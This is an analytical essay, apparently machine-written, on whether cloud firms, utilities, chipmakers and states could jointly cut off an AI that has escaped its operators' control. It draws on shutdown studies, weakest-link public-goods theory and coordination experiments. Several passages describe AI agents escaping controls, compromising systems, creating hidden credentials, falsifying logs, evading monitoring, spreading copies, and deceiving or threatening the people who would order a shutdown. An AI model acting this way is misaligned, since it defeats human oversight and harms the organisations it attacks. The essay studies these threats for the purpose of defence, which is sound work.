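# Could the companies and states an AI depends on jointly cut it off?

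## What an AI depends on and what cutting it off would involve

An AI system can run only on machines that someone has built, powered and connected. The strongest models need large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them, a steady supply of electricity, network links, and accounts that let the software use other companies' services. Many separate firms and governments provide these things. Some people find this reassuring because they think these providers could stop serving a system that became dangerous.

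A supplier is any party whose goods or services an AI system needs to keep running, such as a cloud firm, a chipmaker, a utility or a network operator. Each kind of input, such as electricity or chips, is a layer, and several suppliers often compete within it. A suspect AI is one that some of its suppliers or governments have reason to think is acting outside its operators' control. A cut-off happens when a suspect AI's suppliers jointly withhold support from it. The suppliers and states that try to carry out a cut-off form a coalition.

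The danger considered here is loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, defines this as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study of electrical shutdown, uses the same definition. It distinguishes loss of control from misuse and ordinary system failure, because in those cases the authorities can order an owner to act. "Suspect AI" is a weaker term than either report's, which matters because suppliers would have to act on suspicion, probably before anyone could show that the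 operators had lost control.

### The dependence argument

One reassuring argument is that people can stop an AI by refusing to make its chips or run its power stations, because no AI can yet do either itself.

AI Impacts, a research group, has argued that a powerful AI that suddenly killed everyone on Earth would soon stop running too. Power stations have many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, last about five to seven years. The supply chain for new ones has only a few key firms at each step, in different parts of the world, and much of the necessary knowledge is held by engineers who learned it through apprenticeship.

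In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR guesses that today's AI systems depend on the labour of tens of millions of people. Cotra and Lee disagree about when that number might reach zero. Cotra calls this condition self-sufficient AI, meaning systems so fully joined to mines, factories, chip plants and robots that they could keep growing in number without any human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, with a median guess of fifty, mostly for physical reasons. Robot hands are clumsy, robots break and cost a lot to repair, and if a needed material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the work the machines can't.

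The strongest form of the argument adds that people would see the dependence ending. AI Impacts reasons that an AI planning to do without humans would first have to practise chipmaking and grid maintenance, or else stake its future on untested skills, and that humans could spot a chip plant far more easily than a hidden motive. This is a good point, but it loses some force if Cotra is right to expect companies to train robots and AI systems for these jobs because it is profitable. People would then see the skills develop as ordinary business and have no cause for alarm.

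### Who "people" are

The larger difficulty is that the premise uses "people" to mean tens of millions of workers taken together, while the conclusion uses it to mean somebody who can make a decision and carry it out. AI Impacts showed that an AI would fail if everyone vanished, but it does not follow that it would fail if some suppliers refused. A suspect AI does not need electricity from every firm that sells it. Most of those workers also do not deal with any particular AI system. A technician at a power station serves both the hospital and the data centre, and could not strike against one AI model without striking against the whole town.

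*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grew out of a visit to the UK's foreign ministry, where officials asked whether they could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Part of the answer was to ask who "we" would be. People who rely on a system for their livelihood or comfort have some reason to oppose its removal, and agreement gets harder as the danger gets more ambiguous. The essay lists six properties, any one of which may be enough to make a system hard to unplug: it gains power fast, people fail to notice, it has no single point of failure, others depend on it, it can defend itself, or it can spread.

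Suppliers also have money at stake. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the incentives "are just not aligned" for using a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because shutting a system down hurts a company's competitive position and operations. Governments face a similar problem. When the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, the headline of Hale's (2026) report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, warned that superintelligences from the United States would roll over the country regardless.

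AI Impacts objects that an AI would still have to win over an enormous number of people. This has some weight today, but the AI needs only enough willing people at each layer, and Cotra points out that the required number may fall. Once it is in the thousands or hundreds, a small group of defectors, or of people acting under threat, could be enough. An older Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, describes how AI systems might recruit human allies by deception, blackmail or honest offers, and how those allies might rent servers and property in their own names.

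### The layers, and who could refuse at each

Since "people" will not act as one body, cutting off an AI depends on which parties hold a usable control and what happens when they use it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a piece for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the ways of stopping an AI into intervention levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has one or more intervention owners, meaning whoever has technical control of the switch there, who need not be the developer. The possible actions at each level range from narrow to broad. For example, an infrastructure owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

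Electricity is the least selective thing to cut off, because if utilities and grid operators refused to supply a site, every machine there would lose power, including those of unrelated customers. A cutoff would also often fail at first, because data centres keep backup generators. Quartz (2026) described an incident in which facilities in Fairfax County, Virginia, all switched to theirs at once. Some sites would rely mainly on their own power plants. By July 2026, one risk-analysis firm was tracking 12 such projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). These sites would still depend on whoever delivers their fuel. New Mexico's top land official, for example, rejected a gas pipeline meant for the fuel cells of one 2.5-gigawatt campus, which may cause years of delay.

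The data centre layer includes cloud companies, which rent out computing by the hour, and colocation operators, which rent out space, power and cooling for customers' own equipment. A cloud company can suspend an account, ration its chips or refuse to run a model, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats these as ordinary tools already in wide use. The paper also notes that a customer can move to a provider in a laxer jurisdiction, and that these measures do not reach machines that an organisation owns and keeps on its own premises.

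Cutting off an AI's chip supply would take effect more slowly than cutting off the other things it depends on. A chipmaker that stops selling to a suspect AI's operators does nothing to the chips they already have. Because chips last five to seven years, a refusal to sell would stop the system from growing and then gradually shrink it, which helps little in an emergency. Several proposals would change this by having chips stop unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to run. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI described to Hall a chip that must receive a message every minute or cease to operate. *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes that such designs reverse the default, since the machine halts when nobody acts. They would let a seller cut off chips it had already sold, with immediate effect. For now, enforcement built into the hardware remains largely theoretical.

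The network layer belongs to the companies that carry traffic and the exchanges where their networks meet, which can block a single address or cut many connections at once. A model cut off this way might keep computing, but it could no longer reach anything. Revoking credentials is a narrower measure. An AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own as well as answering questions, uses digital keys and tokens to enter other services. The organisations that issue these can revoke them, though only if someone knows they exist. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* notes that this control sits outside the agent's own software, so the agent cannot overrule it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account.

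The last dependency is access to the model itself. A trained model is stored as its weights, a file of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips) can run it. Many developers keep the weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. Such a developer can cut off everyone who relies on its service by switching it off, though a copy of the weights held by someone else would keep working. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, links a brief shut-off of cutting-edge American models to growing European interest in AI that does not depend on the United States.

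Because of these differences, the control has to match the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues write that a developer could stop a criminal who uses its commercial model by blocking an address or restricting an account. Stopping an agent that has escaped its confinement without its operator's knowledge may take several broader controls at once, held by different parties. The researchers write that before anyone gives an order, somebody needs to know where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive effective action would be, who owns that control and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

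### The escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses into six rungs, with the cheapest and most precise at the bottom.

| Rung | Action | Who would act | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect voluntarily, revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that no human knows about |
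| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force disconnection from the network | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | One missed path is enough to spoil it, and the legal powers are untested or fit badly |
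| 6 | Disconnect from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site going, or the agent uses compute outside US jurisdiction |

The lower rungs of the ladder require action by one or two firms, which may be enough, while rung 5 requires action by many. The ladder leaves out chips, which makes sense because a refusal to sell them would take effect slowly.

Cutting the power becomes an option only when the other responses have failed, and the study gives four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the system is running autonomously. The system may be compromised, with its own credentials and monitoring used against the people in charge. Or people may not agree quickly enough that the AI has crossed the threshold.

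Colgan and colleagues argue that multiplying the probabilities of these four failures makes all four at once look too unlikely, because a capable AI could bring them about. It could persuade, deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data so that nothing looked wrong. The evidence is uneven. Agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators, and tests have shown signs that agents can get round monitoring. The idea that an AI would deliberately arrange every failure together is an inference about more capable systems. It still seems the right case to plan for, since independent failures are easier to deal with.

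### Three situations

How hard it would be to cut off a suspect AI depends mostly on where it is running and who is willing to stop it. Three situations cover most of the possibilities.

In situation A, only a cooperative developer serves the model. The weights stay on machines it controls or rents, and it wants to stop the system as soon as it knows something is wrong. Vermeer calls a local switch of this kind "probably technically trivial", since it only takes unplugging a cable. Noticing the problem and deciding to act are harder. After OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI rewrote its procedure so that staff must pause a flagged agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This helps only if the agent is flagged. Axios reported that when the monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier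 Anthropic model, was tested, only 8 of 40 simulated attacks were caught in every trial.

In situation B, the system runs on known hardware, but its operator will not or cannot stop it. In Colgan and colleagues' main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model for private use, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a colocation data centre. The licence gives the developer no operational control over the resulting system. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. The agent has also falsified the firm's logs, so they contain no sign of this. Outside companies would have to act, including the data centre operator, the network companies and perhaps the power utility.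 Colgan and colleagues conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power fast enough.

In situation C, copies run in many unknown places, which is possible because running a model takes far less compute than training it. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using an enormous body of data, while running the model only applies the finished weights to each request. The sites that could run a model are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have trained it. Cold Takes estimated, based on assumptions about a future human-level system, that the compute used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

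An AI system with many copies may still be controllable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the others depend on it or can also be interrupted, and that isolation, monitoring and coordinated shutdown procedures can preserve control over a distributed system. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Speed may determine which kind of incident situation C becomes. Colgan and colleagues think a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, and they believe some agents can already move quickly to almost any device. A coalition would have to find each copy before cutting it off, and some of the suppliers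 it needed would not know they were supplying one.

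## How many suppliers must refuse for a cut-off to work

The number of refusals a cut-off needs depends on how the suppliers' separate decisions combine. Economists met the same problem with public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit everyone in a group whoever pays for them. They usually assumed that individual contributions add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983, corrected 1985) describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only what its least generous member provides. The correction gives this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is member i's contribution and X is the amount everybody gets. A sea wall works this way, because the water comes in at the lowest section. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough for all of them.

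Suppliers within a layer can usually replace one another, so a layer closes only if every supplier in it refuses. If nineteen cloud firms turn the suspect AI away and the twentieth serves it, the cloud layer is still open. But the AI needs every layer, so losing one is enough to stop it. Imagine an AI that depends on three layers, with 2, 20 and 200 suppliers. The two suppliers in the smallest layer could stop it by refusing, even if the other 220 kept serving it. If one supplier in each layer kept serving it, the other 219 could refuse without stopping it.

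Suppose that a layer has n suppliers and that each refuses with probability p, independently of the others. The layer closes with probability p^n. The cut-off fails only if every layer stays open, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p₁^n₁) × (1 − p₂^n₂) × …

with one bracket for each layer. The table uses invented values of p for the three layers.

| Suppliers in the layer | Chance that each refuses | Chance that all refuse |
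|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

The cut-off fails only if all three layers stay open, which has a probability of 0.19 × 0.64 × 0.87, or about 0.11, so it succeeds about 89% of the time. With the two-supplier layer alone, it would succeed 81% of the time. The other 220 suppliers add eight percentage points, although each of them is more likely to refuse than either of the two. For the largest layer to be as likely to close as the smallest, each of its suppliers would have to refuse with probability 0.999.

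The result depends heavily on the two firms. If each would refuse with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, the overall chance drops to 72%. The formula also leaves out time, and a concentrated layer helps in an emergency only if losing it would affect the AI quickly. If the two firms were chipmakers, the suspect AI could run for years on the chips it already had, so in an emergency the coalition would have to rely on the other two layers, which together give it a 44% chance. This case is realistic because the chip supply chain has only a few key firms at each step.

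### When suppliers decide for the same reason

Real suppliers' decisions will not be independent, because they read the same news, answer to the same governments and may rely on the same monitoring data. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that they all believe a false report that the suspect AI is under control, and so none refuses. Otherwise they decide separately, as before. The cut-off then succeeds about 72% of the time, and adding layers cannot raise that above 80%. With independent suppliers, three more layers like the smallest one would have raised the chance of success from 89% to over 99.9%. Political pressure on every supplier to keep the AI running would have the same effect as the false report.

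A shared cause can also help the coalition. Suppose the 200 suppliers in the largest layer each still refuse 99% of the time, but always together, because they all follow one regulator. The layer then closes 99% of the time instead of 13%, because only one decision has to be right. On these assumptions, a coalition would do best if the suppliers within each layer acted together, but different layers answered to different authorities, each with its own evidence. One bad judgment could not then keep every layer open, but it could cut off a harmless AI, because any of the authorities could do that alone.

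### What people do when everyone's effort is necessary

The formula takes p as given, but a supplier's willingness to refuse depends partly on what it expects the others to do. Most of the evidence on how people handle this comes from laboratory games. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot, as theory predicts. Free riding means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to provide it. The result is encouraging within a layer, where a supplier that fails to refuse spoils the cut-off for itself as well, but less so between layers, where cloud firms can hope that the utilities will cut off the AI instead.

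Even where nobody has a reason to free ride, doubt about whether others will do their part can ruin a joint effort. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil asked groups of 14 to 16 students to choose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) gives the payments. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7, and 70 cents if all chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got 10 cents. After each round the students normally learned only the lowest number.

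When everyone in a group chose 7, nobody could gain by choosing another number, yet choices in the large groups fell. They varied widely in the first round, and by the tenth, 72% of the students were choosing 1. Fixed pairs did far better, with 90% of players reaching 7 within seven rounds. When players changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines these results with those of several later experiments, and in the combined results success disappears quickly as groups grow.

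| Players | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 in round five | Lowest choice was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Crawford's explanation is close to the layer formula. If each player has some fixed chance of finding 7 the obvious choice, then the larger the group, the smaller the chance that every player does. Players who expect this choose low numbers, and their choices bring about the result they expected.

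In another stage of the experiment, van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of choosing high numbers. In the first round 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did. When the cost returned, 84% were down to 1 within five rounds. A shutdown drill in which suppliers lose no revenue can show that they know how to refuse, but it is weak evidence that they would refuse if it cost them money.

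### What helps groups recover

Weber's own experiment suggests that a coalition should start small. Five groups played the same kind of game with all twelve students from the beginning, and in all five the lowest choice fell to 1. Nine other groups began as pairs and gradually added members, who saw every earlier result. At twelve members, everyone in three of these groups still chose 7, the lowest choice in another three had fallen to 1, and in the last three it was 3, 4 or 5. Three more groups grew in the same way without showing newcomers the earlier results, and in all three the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. In a related experiment, Weber let a participant decide how fast to expand. All four of these managers expanded too quickly at first, but two started again more slowly and succeeded.

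Incentives can help too, perhaps more as a signal than as a reward. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, put students in groups of four and paid a bonus that depended on whoever worked least. In a group stuck at zero effort, a member had to be 94% sure that each of the other three would work harder before it made sense to do the same at the lowest bonus, and 76% sure at the highest. In a layer of twenty, the same calculation gives about 99% and 96%, so raising the bonus lowers the required confidence much less.

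After ten rounds at the lowest bonus, 45 of the 58 groups had at least one member making no effort. Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus for 38 of these. Ten rounds later, all four members were at full effort in 15 groups, while 11 groups still had at least one member making no effort. A small rise worked as well as a large one, and groups with no rise did not improve. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the rise mattered mainly because it gave everyone a chance to change at the same time. When they later cut the bonus back to its original level, effort fell, but not to where it had started. A government that promised to cover suppliers' losses might therefore get much of the benefit from a modest, temporary offer, if every supplier knew the others had received it.

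Members of these groups could see what every other member had done. Brandts and Cooper report that recovery is substantially less likely when people see only the group's lowest effort, which is an argument for publishing the names of suppliers that have refused.

Some remedies carry over less well to a cut-off. The economist Arno Riedl and colleagues found that groups of any size reached full cooperation when members could choose whom to interact with, because high performers shut out low ones until they improved. But a cloud firm shut out of the coalition can keep serving the suspect AI. Excluding it would help only if it lost something it needed, such as chips or network access. Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025) found in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* that groups also did better when members bargained over how to divide what they had jointly produced. Safety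 is hard to divide, so a coalition would need money or contracts to bargain over.

### How far students resemble suppliers

The stakes in these games were small, with students in the original experiment able to earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. Firms and governments have far more to lose, but they can also talk to each other and sign agreements. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reviews the later experiments and concludes that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because communication, repeated contact and seeing what others are doing all tend to prevent it. It also acknowledges that researchers have paid little attention to whether these results hold in the real world. Experience may help as well. In *Are Experienced Managers Experts at Overcoming Coordination Failure?* (Cooper, 2006), executives with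 at least ten years of work experience turned failing groups around faster than undergraduates did, because more of the executives sent the kind of messages that worked.

A coalition attempting a cut-off would lack some advantages of the groups that succeeded in the experiments. The students usually had many rounds to learn about each other, while a coalition may get only one. The students also all wanted the same outcome, whereas some suppliers may prefer to keep the AI running. Weber notes that large groups struggle even when their members can talk. The experiments are good evidence that unanimity gets harder very quickly as numbers rise, and that doubt alone can prevent it, but they give no usable estimate of p for a power company or a chipmaker.

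### When taking away some of the compute is worth it

Every supplier must refuse only if a single holdout could meet all of the AI's needs. If twenty cloud firms each have spare capacity for half of what the suspect AI needs, it must find two willing firms, so nineteen refusals are enough to cut it off. If each firm independently refuses with probability 0.95, the chance of a successful cut-off rises from 36% when all twenty must refuse to 74% when nineteen are enough. If the AI needs three firms, the chance is 92%. The experiments give some support to the idea that a cut-off is easier when it need not be unanimous. When payment depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest, groups of nine settled near where they had started and did not fall to the lowest choice. Devetag and Ortmann warn that the two games' payments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is not clean.

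Even if the coalition falls short of that threshold, each refusal takes away some compute, and these losses simply add together. How much this helps depends on what the AI uses its compute for. Training a stronger successor takes far more compute than running the existing model, so a coalition could stop the training without stopping the AI from operating. An AI searching thousands of networks for weaknesses would slow down roughly in proportion to the compute it lost, which would give investigators time to trace copies and revoke credentials.

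A partial cut does little against harm that takes few machines. One copy of an AI with stolen credentials for a water utility does not need a data centre. The AI or its operator would also choose which work to drop, so if the harmful work used a tenth of its machines, a coalition could remove 80% of them without interrupting it. Cold Takes estimates that the compute used to train a future human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it. A 99% cut would then still leave several million.

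A partial cut-off also warns the AI and its operators, who learn which suppliers have refused while they can still move elsewhere. If a coalition expects every supplier in a layer to refuse within days, it may do better to wait than to start with the two firms that are ready now. The case for starting at once is strongest when the harm is already under way and grows with the AI's compute.

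## When refusing pays only if others refuse too

The students in the weakest-link games all earned more if everyone cooperated. A supplier deciding whether to refuse a suspect AI may not be better off even if every supplier refused. Its choice depends on what it would lose by refusing, how much of the AI's harm it would suffer, and whether refusing alone would do any good.

### Two cloud firms

Suppose two cloud firms serve a suspect AI, and either could meet all its needs alone. Refusing costs a firm c, in lost revenue and perhaps a lawsuit. If both refuse, the AI stops, which spares each firm a harm H. In the table, c is 10 and H is 100, and results are relative to both firms continuing to serve the AI. Each cell gives firm A's result, then firm B's.

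| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 90, 90 | −10, 0 |
| A serves | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

Each firm does best by copying the other. If B refuses, A gains 90 by refusing too, and if B serves, A loses 10 by refusing. Both refusing and both serving are therefore stable outcomes, because neither firm gains by switching alone. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if enough others will, but not otherwise.

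If H were 6, neither firm would refuse, and neither would regret it, because joint refusal would leave each 4 worse off. Only other people would lose from the firms' decision to serve. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both firms would gain by refusing together, yet each does better by serving, whatever the other does. This can happen when a single refusal prevents some of the harm. Suppose each refusal removes half of the harm and H is 16.

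| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| A serves | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

A gets 2 more by serving than by refusing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both firms serve and get nothing, although each would have got 6 if both had refused.

With n suppliers, the same thing happens whenever c is more than H/n but less than H. Suppose there are twenty suppliers, H is again 100 and c is 10. If each refusal removes a twentieth of the harm, refusing saves a firm 5 but costs it 10. So nobody refuses, though each firm would be 90 better off if they all did. If the harm disappears only when all twenty refuse, the same firms, with the same H and c, are in an assurance game.

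### How sure a supplier has to be

When all n suppliers must refuse, a supplier gets H only if the other n − 1 do their part. If each of them refuses independently with probability q, the chance that they all do is q^(n−1). Refusing is then worthwhile if

H × q^(n−1) > c

which means that q must exceed (c/H)^(1/(n−1)). Doubt about the AI raises the requirement, because a supplier pays c whether or not the danger turns out to be real. If it thinks the AI is dangerous with probability 0.3, it can expect to be spared only 30, and q becomes the chance that each other supplier refuses if the danger is real. The table keeps H at 100 and c at 10.

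| Suppliers that must all refuse | q needed if the AI is certainly dangerous | q needed if the chance of danger is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.988 | 0.994 |

Even if the danger, H, were 1,000 instead of 100, each of twenty suppliers would still need to be 78% sure that each of the others would refuse.

The earlier calculation for a layer of twenty suppliers assumed that each refuses with probability 0.95. A supplier that assumed the same of the others would refuse only if it thought the chance of danger was above about 27%. Otherwise it would supply the AI, and the 0.95 assumption would be wrong.

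### How small doubts spread

The assurance game has two stable outcomes, so something else must determine which one occurs. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a criterion called risk dominance. In a game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. With H at 100 and c at 10, refusing is risk dominant for the two cloud firms, because half of 100 is well above 10.

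van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, gave a reason to expect this outcome. In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a slight error of its own. They proved that in two-player games, as the errors shrink towards zero, careful reasoning forces both players to the risk-dominant action. They extended the argument to larger groups in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. "Stag hunt" is another name for the assurance game, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, and who leave if a hare runs past.

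The result for large groups is discouraging. Suppose that a cut-off works only if all twenty suppliers refuse, that refusing costs each of them 10, and that each makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of H. A firm whose estimate is 9 will serve, because even a complete cut-off would save it less than refusing costs. A firm whose estimate is 11 would gain a little if everyone refused, but it knows that one of the other nineteen may well have estimated 9, so it also serves. A firm whose estimate is 13 then has to worry that another firm's estimate is 11, and the same reasoning applies to firms with higher estimates.

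The reasoning stops at 200. A firm whose estimate is exactly at the point where suppliers start refusing can't tell whether its estimate is high or low compared with the others. The chance that it has the lowest of the twenty, and that the other nineteen therefore refuse, is one in twenty. Refusing is then worth H/20 to the firm, which covers the cost of 10 only if H is at least 200. In general, H must be at least n times c. With H at 100, all twenty suppliers keep serving, although each is nearly certain that all of them would be 90 better off if they all refused. A lone refusal pays in the prisoner's dilemma under the same condition, so slight private doubt can make an assurance game end the same way. Smaller errors in the estimates add steps to the argument but don't change the result.

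A harm above 200 doesn't guarantee refusal either. The theory predicts refusal in that case only if a supplier might sometimes have reason to refuse whatever the others did, for example because it feared prosecution. Otherwise, a supplier that expects nobody else to refuse still does better by serving.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, a survey of the theory, explain that a supplier can treat every possible number of other refusals as equally likely and pick its best action. This leads to the same decision as twenty steps of reasoning about other suppliers' reasoning, which executives may well not follow.

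The kind of doubt matters more. Van Damme and Carlsson also considered hunters who each have a small, independent chance of meeting a hare. Cooperation can then survive on the same condition as in the table above, so twenty suppliers could each have up to an 11% chance of dropping out for private reasons. Separate estimates of a shared fact undermine cooperation, because a firm with a low estimate has reason to think that others have low ones too. Van Damme and Carlsson concluded that the right model depends on the case, and doubt about whether an AI is out of control is mostly doubt about a shared fact. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, add that with more players or actions the outcome may depend on the fine details of the errors, so the figure of 200 is a rough guide at best.

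Laboratory behaviour only partly follows the theory. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments on the two-player stag hunt, with 970 participants who could not talk beforehand, and ran a new one. Risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to cooperate. In some sessions where cooperating was not risk dominant, everybody was cooperating by the eighth round, and in others nobody was. Cooperation did become more common as the highest chance of the other player defecting at which cooperating was still the better choice rose. That limit is 90% for two cloud firms with H at 100 and c at 10. With twenty suppliers, it is only about 11% for each of the others.

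### Experiments on avoiding a catastrophe

The closest experimental match to a cut-off comes from research on climate agreements, where a group must together do enough to avoid a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, knowing the pledges were not binding. After five practice rounds with other partners, they played once for money.

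Barrett and Dannenberg varied what the students knew. Some groups knew both the threshold and the loss. Others knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. The rest did not know the exact threshold, which could be from 100 to 200 chips, and their loss was either fixed or uncertain.

| What the group knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
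| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. This need not contradict the theory of global games, because these students all had the same information about the loss and knew that they did, so nobody had to wonder whether someone else had a lower estimate. Uncertainty about the threshold was disastrous because it made holding back profitable. Contributing an expensive chip costs its owner 95 cents after the 5 cents it earns back. If the threshold is certain and the others have contributed just enough, holding back one chip loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, holding back one chip raises the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which costs 15 cents on average. That is less than the 95 cents saved, so the assurance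 game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

On this reasoning, the change should come when the range is about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with groups of ten and several threshold ranges centred on 150. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group escaped.

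For suppliers, the threshold is the number of refusals that would stop the AI. Suppose again that there are twenty suppliers, with H at 100 and c at 10, and that nineteen are already refusing. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 16 to 20, the last refusal adds a one-in-five chance of success, worth 20, which is more than c. If it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20, the last refusal is worth only 5, which is less than c. As shown in the previous section, a cut-off is easier if it need not be unanimous, but that advantage may disappear if nobody knows how many refusals are enough.

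Later experiments support the main result but make it less stark. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds, so that they could see each other's contributions. Of the groups that knew the threshold was $120, 90% reached it, compared with 30% of those that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Other groups started with the same wide range but received a surprise warning halfway through. When the warning narrowed the range to $108–$132, 70% of groups reached $120. When it narrowed the range to $84–$156, 40% did. With ten groups in each condition, even the larger improvement could be chance. Only 20% of the groups with the more precise warning reached $132, the sum that would have guaranteed their safety.

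The largest of these experiments, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* by Hurlstone, White and Newell, involved 750 people in groups of five. Each person had 40 tokens and lost 90% of whatever they had left if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. When the average threshold was half of the group's tokens, every group that knew the exact threshold reached it, and 80% of groups facing an uncertain one reached the average. When the average was three-quarters of the tokens, those shares fell to 64% and 28%. Knowing the threshold was not always enough when groups had to give up more to reach it, which is a reason to doubt that clear evidence alone would persuade suppliers who stood to lose a major customer.

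### What could make suppliers act together

If an AI plainly threatens everyone, including its suppliers, there is a good case that the suppliers could agree to cut it off. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when avoiding a disaster is worth far more than it costs, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because anyone who breaks it brings the disaster on themselves too. In the experiments with a known threshold, 98% of the students contributed at least what they had pledged, even though they faced no penalty for breaking their word. When the threshold was uncertain, most contributed less than they had pledged.

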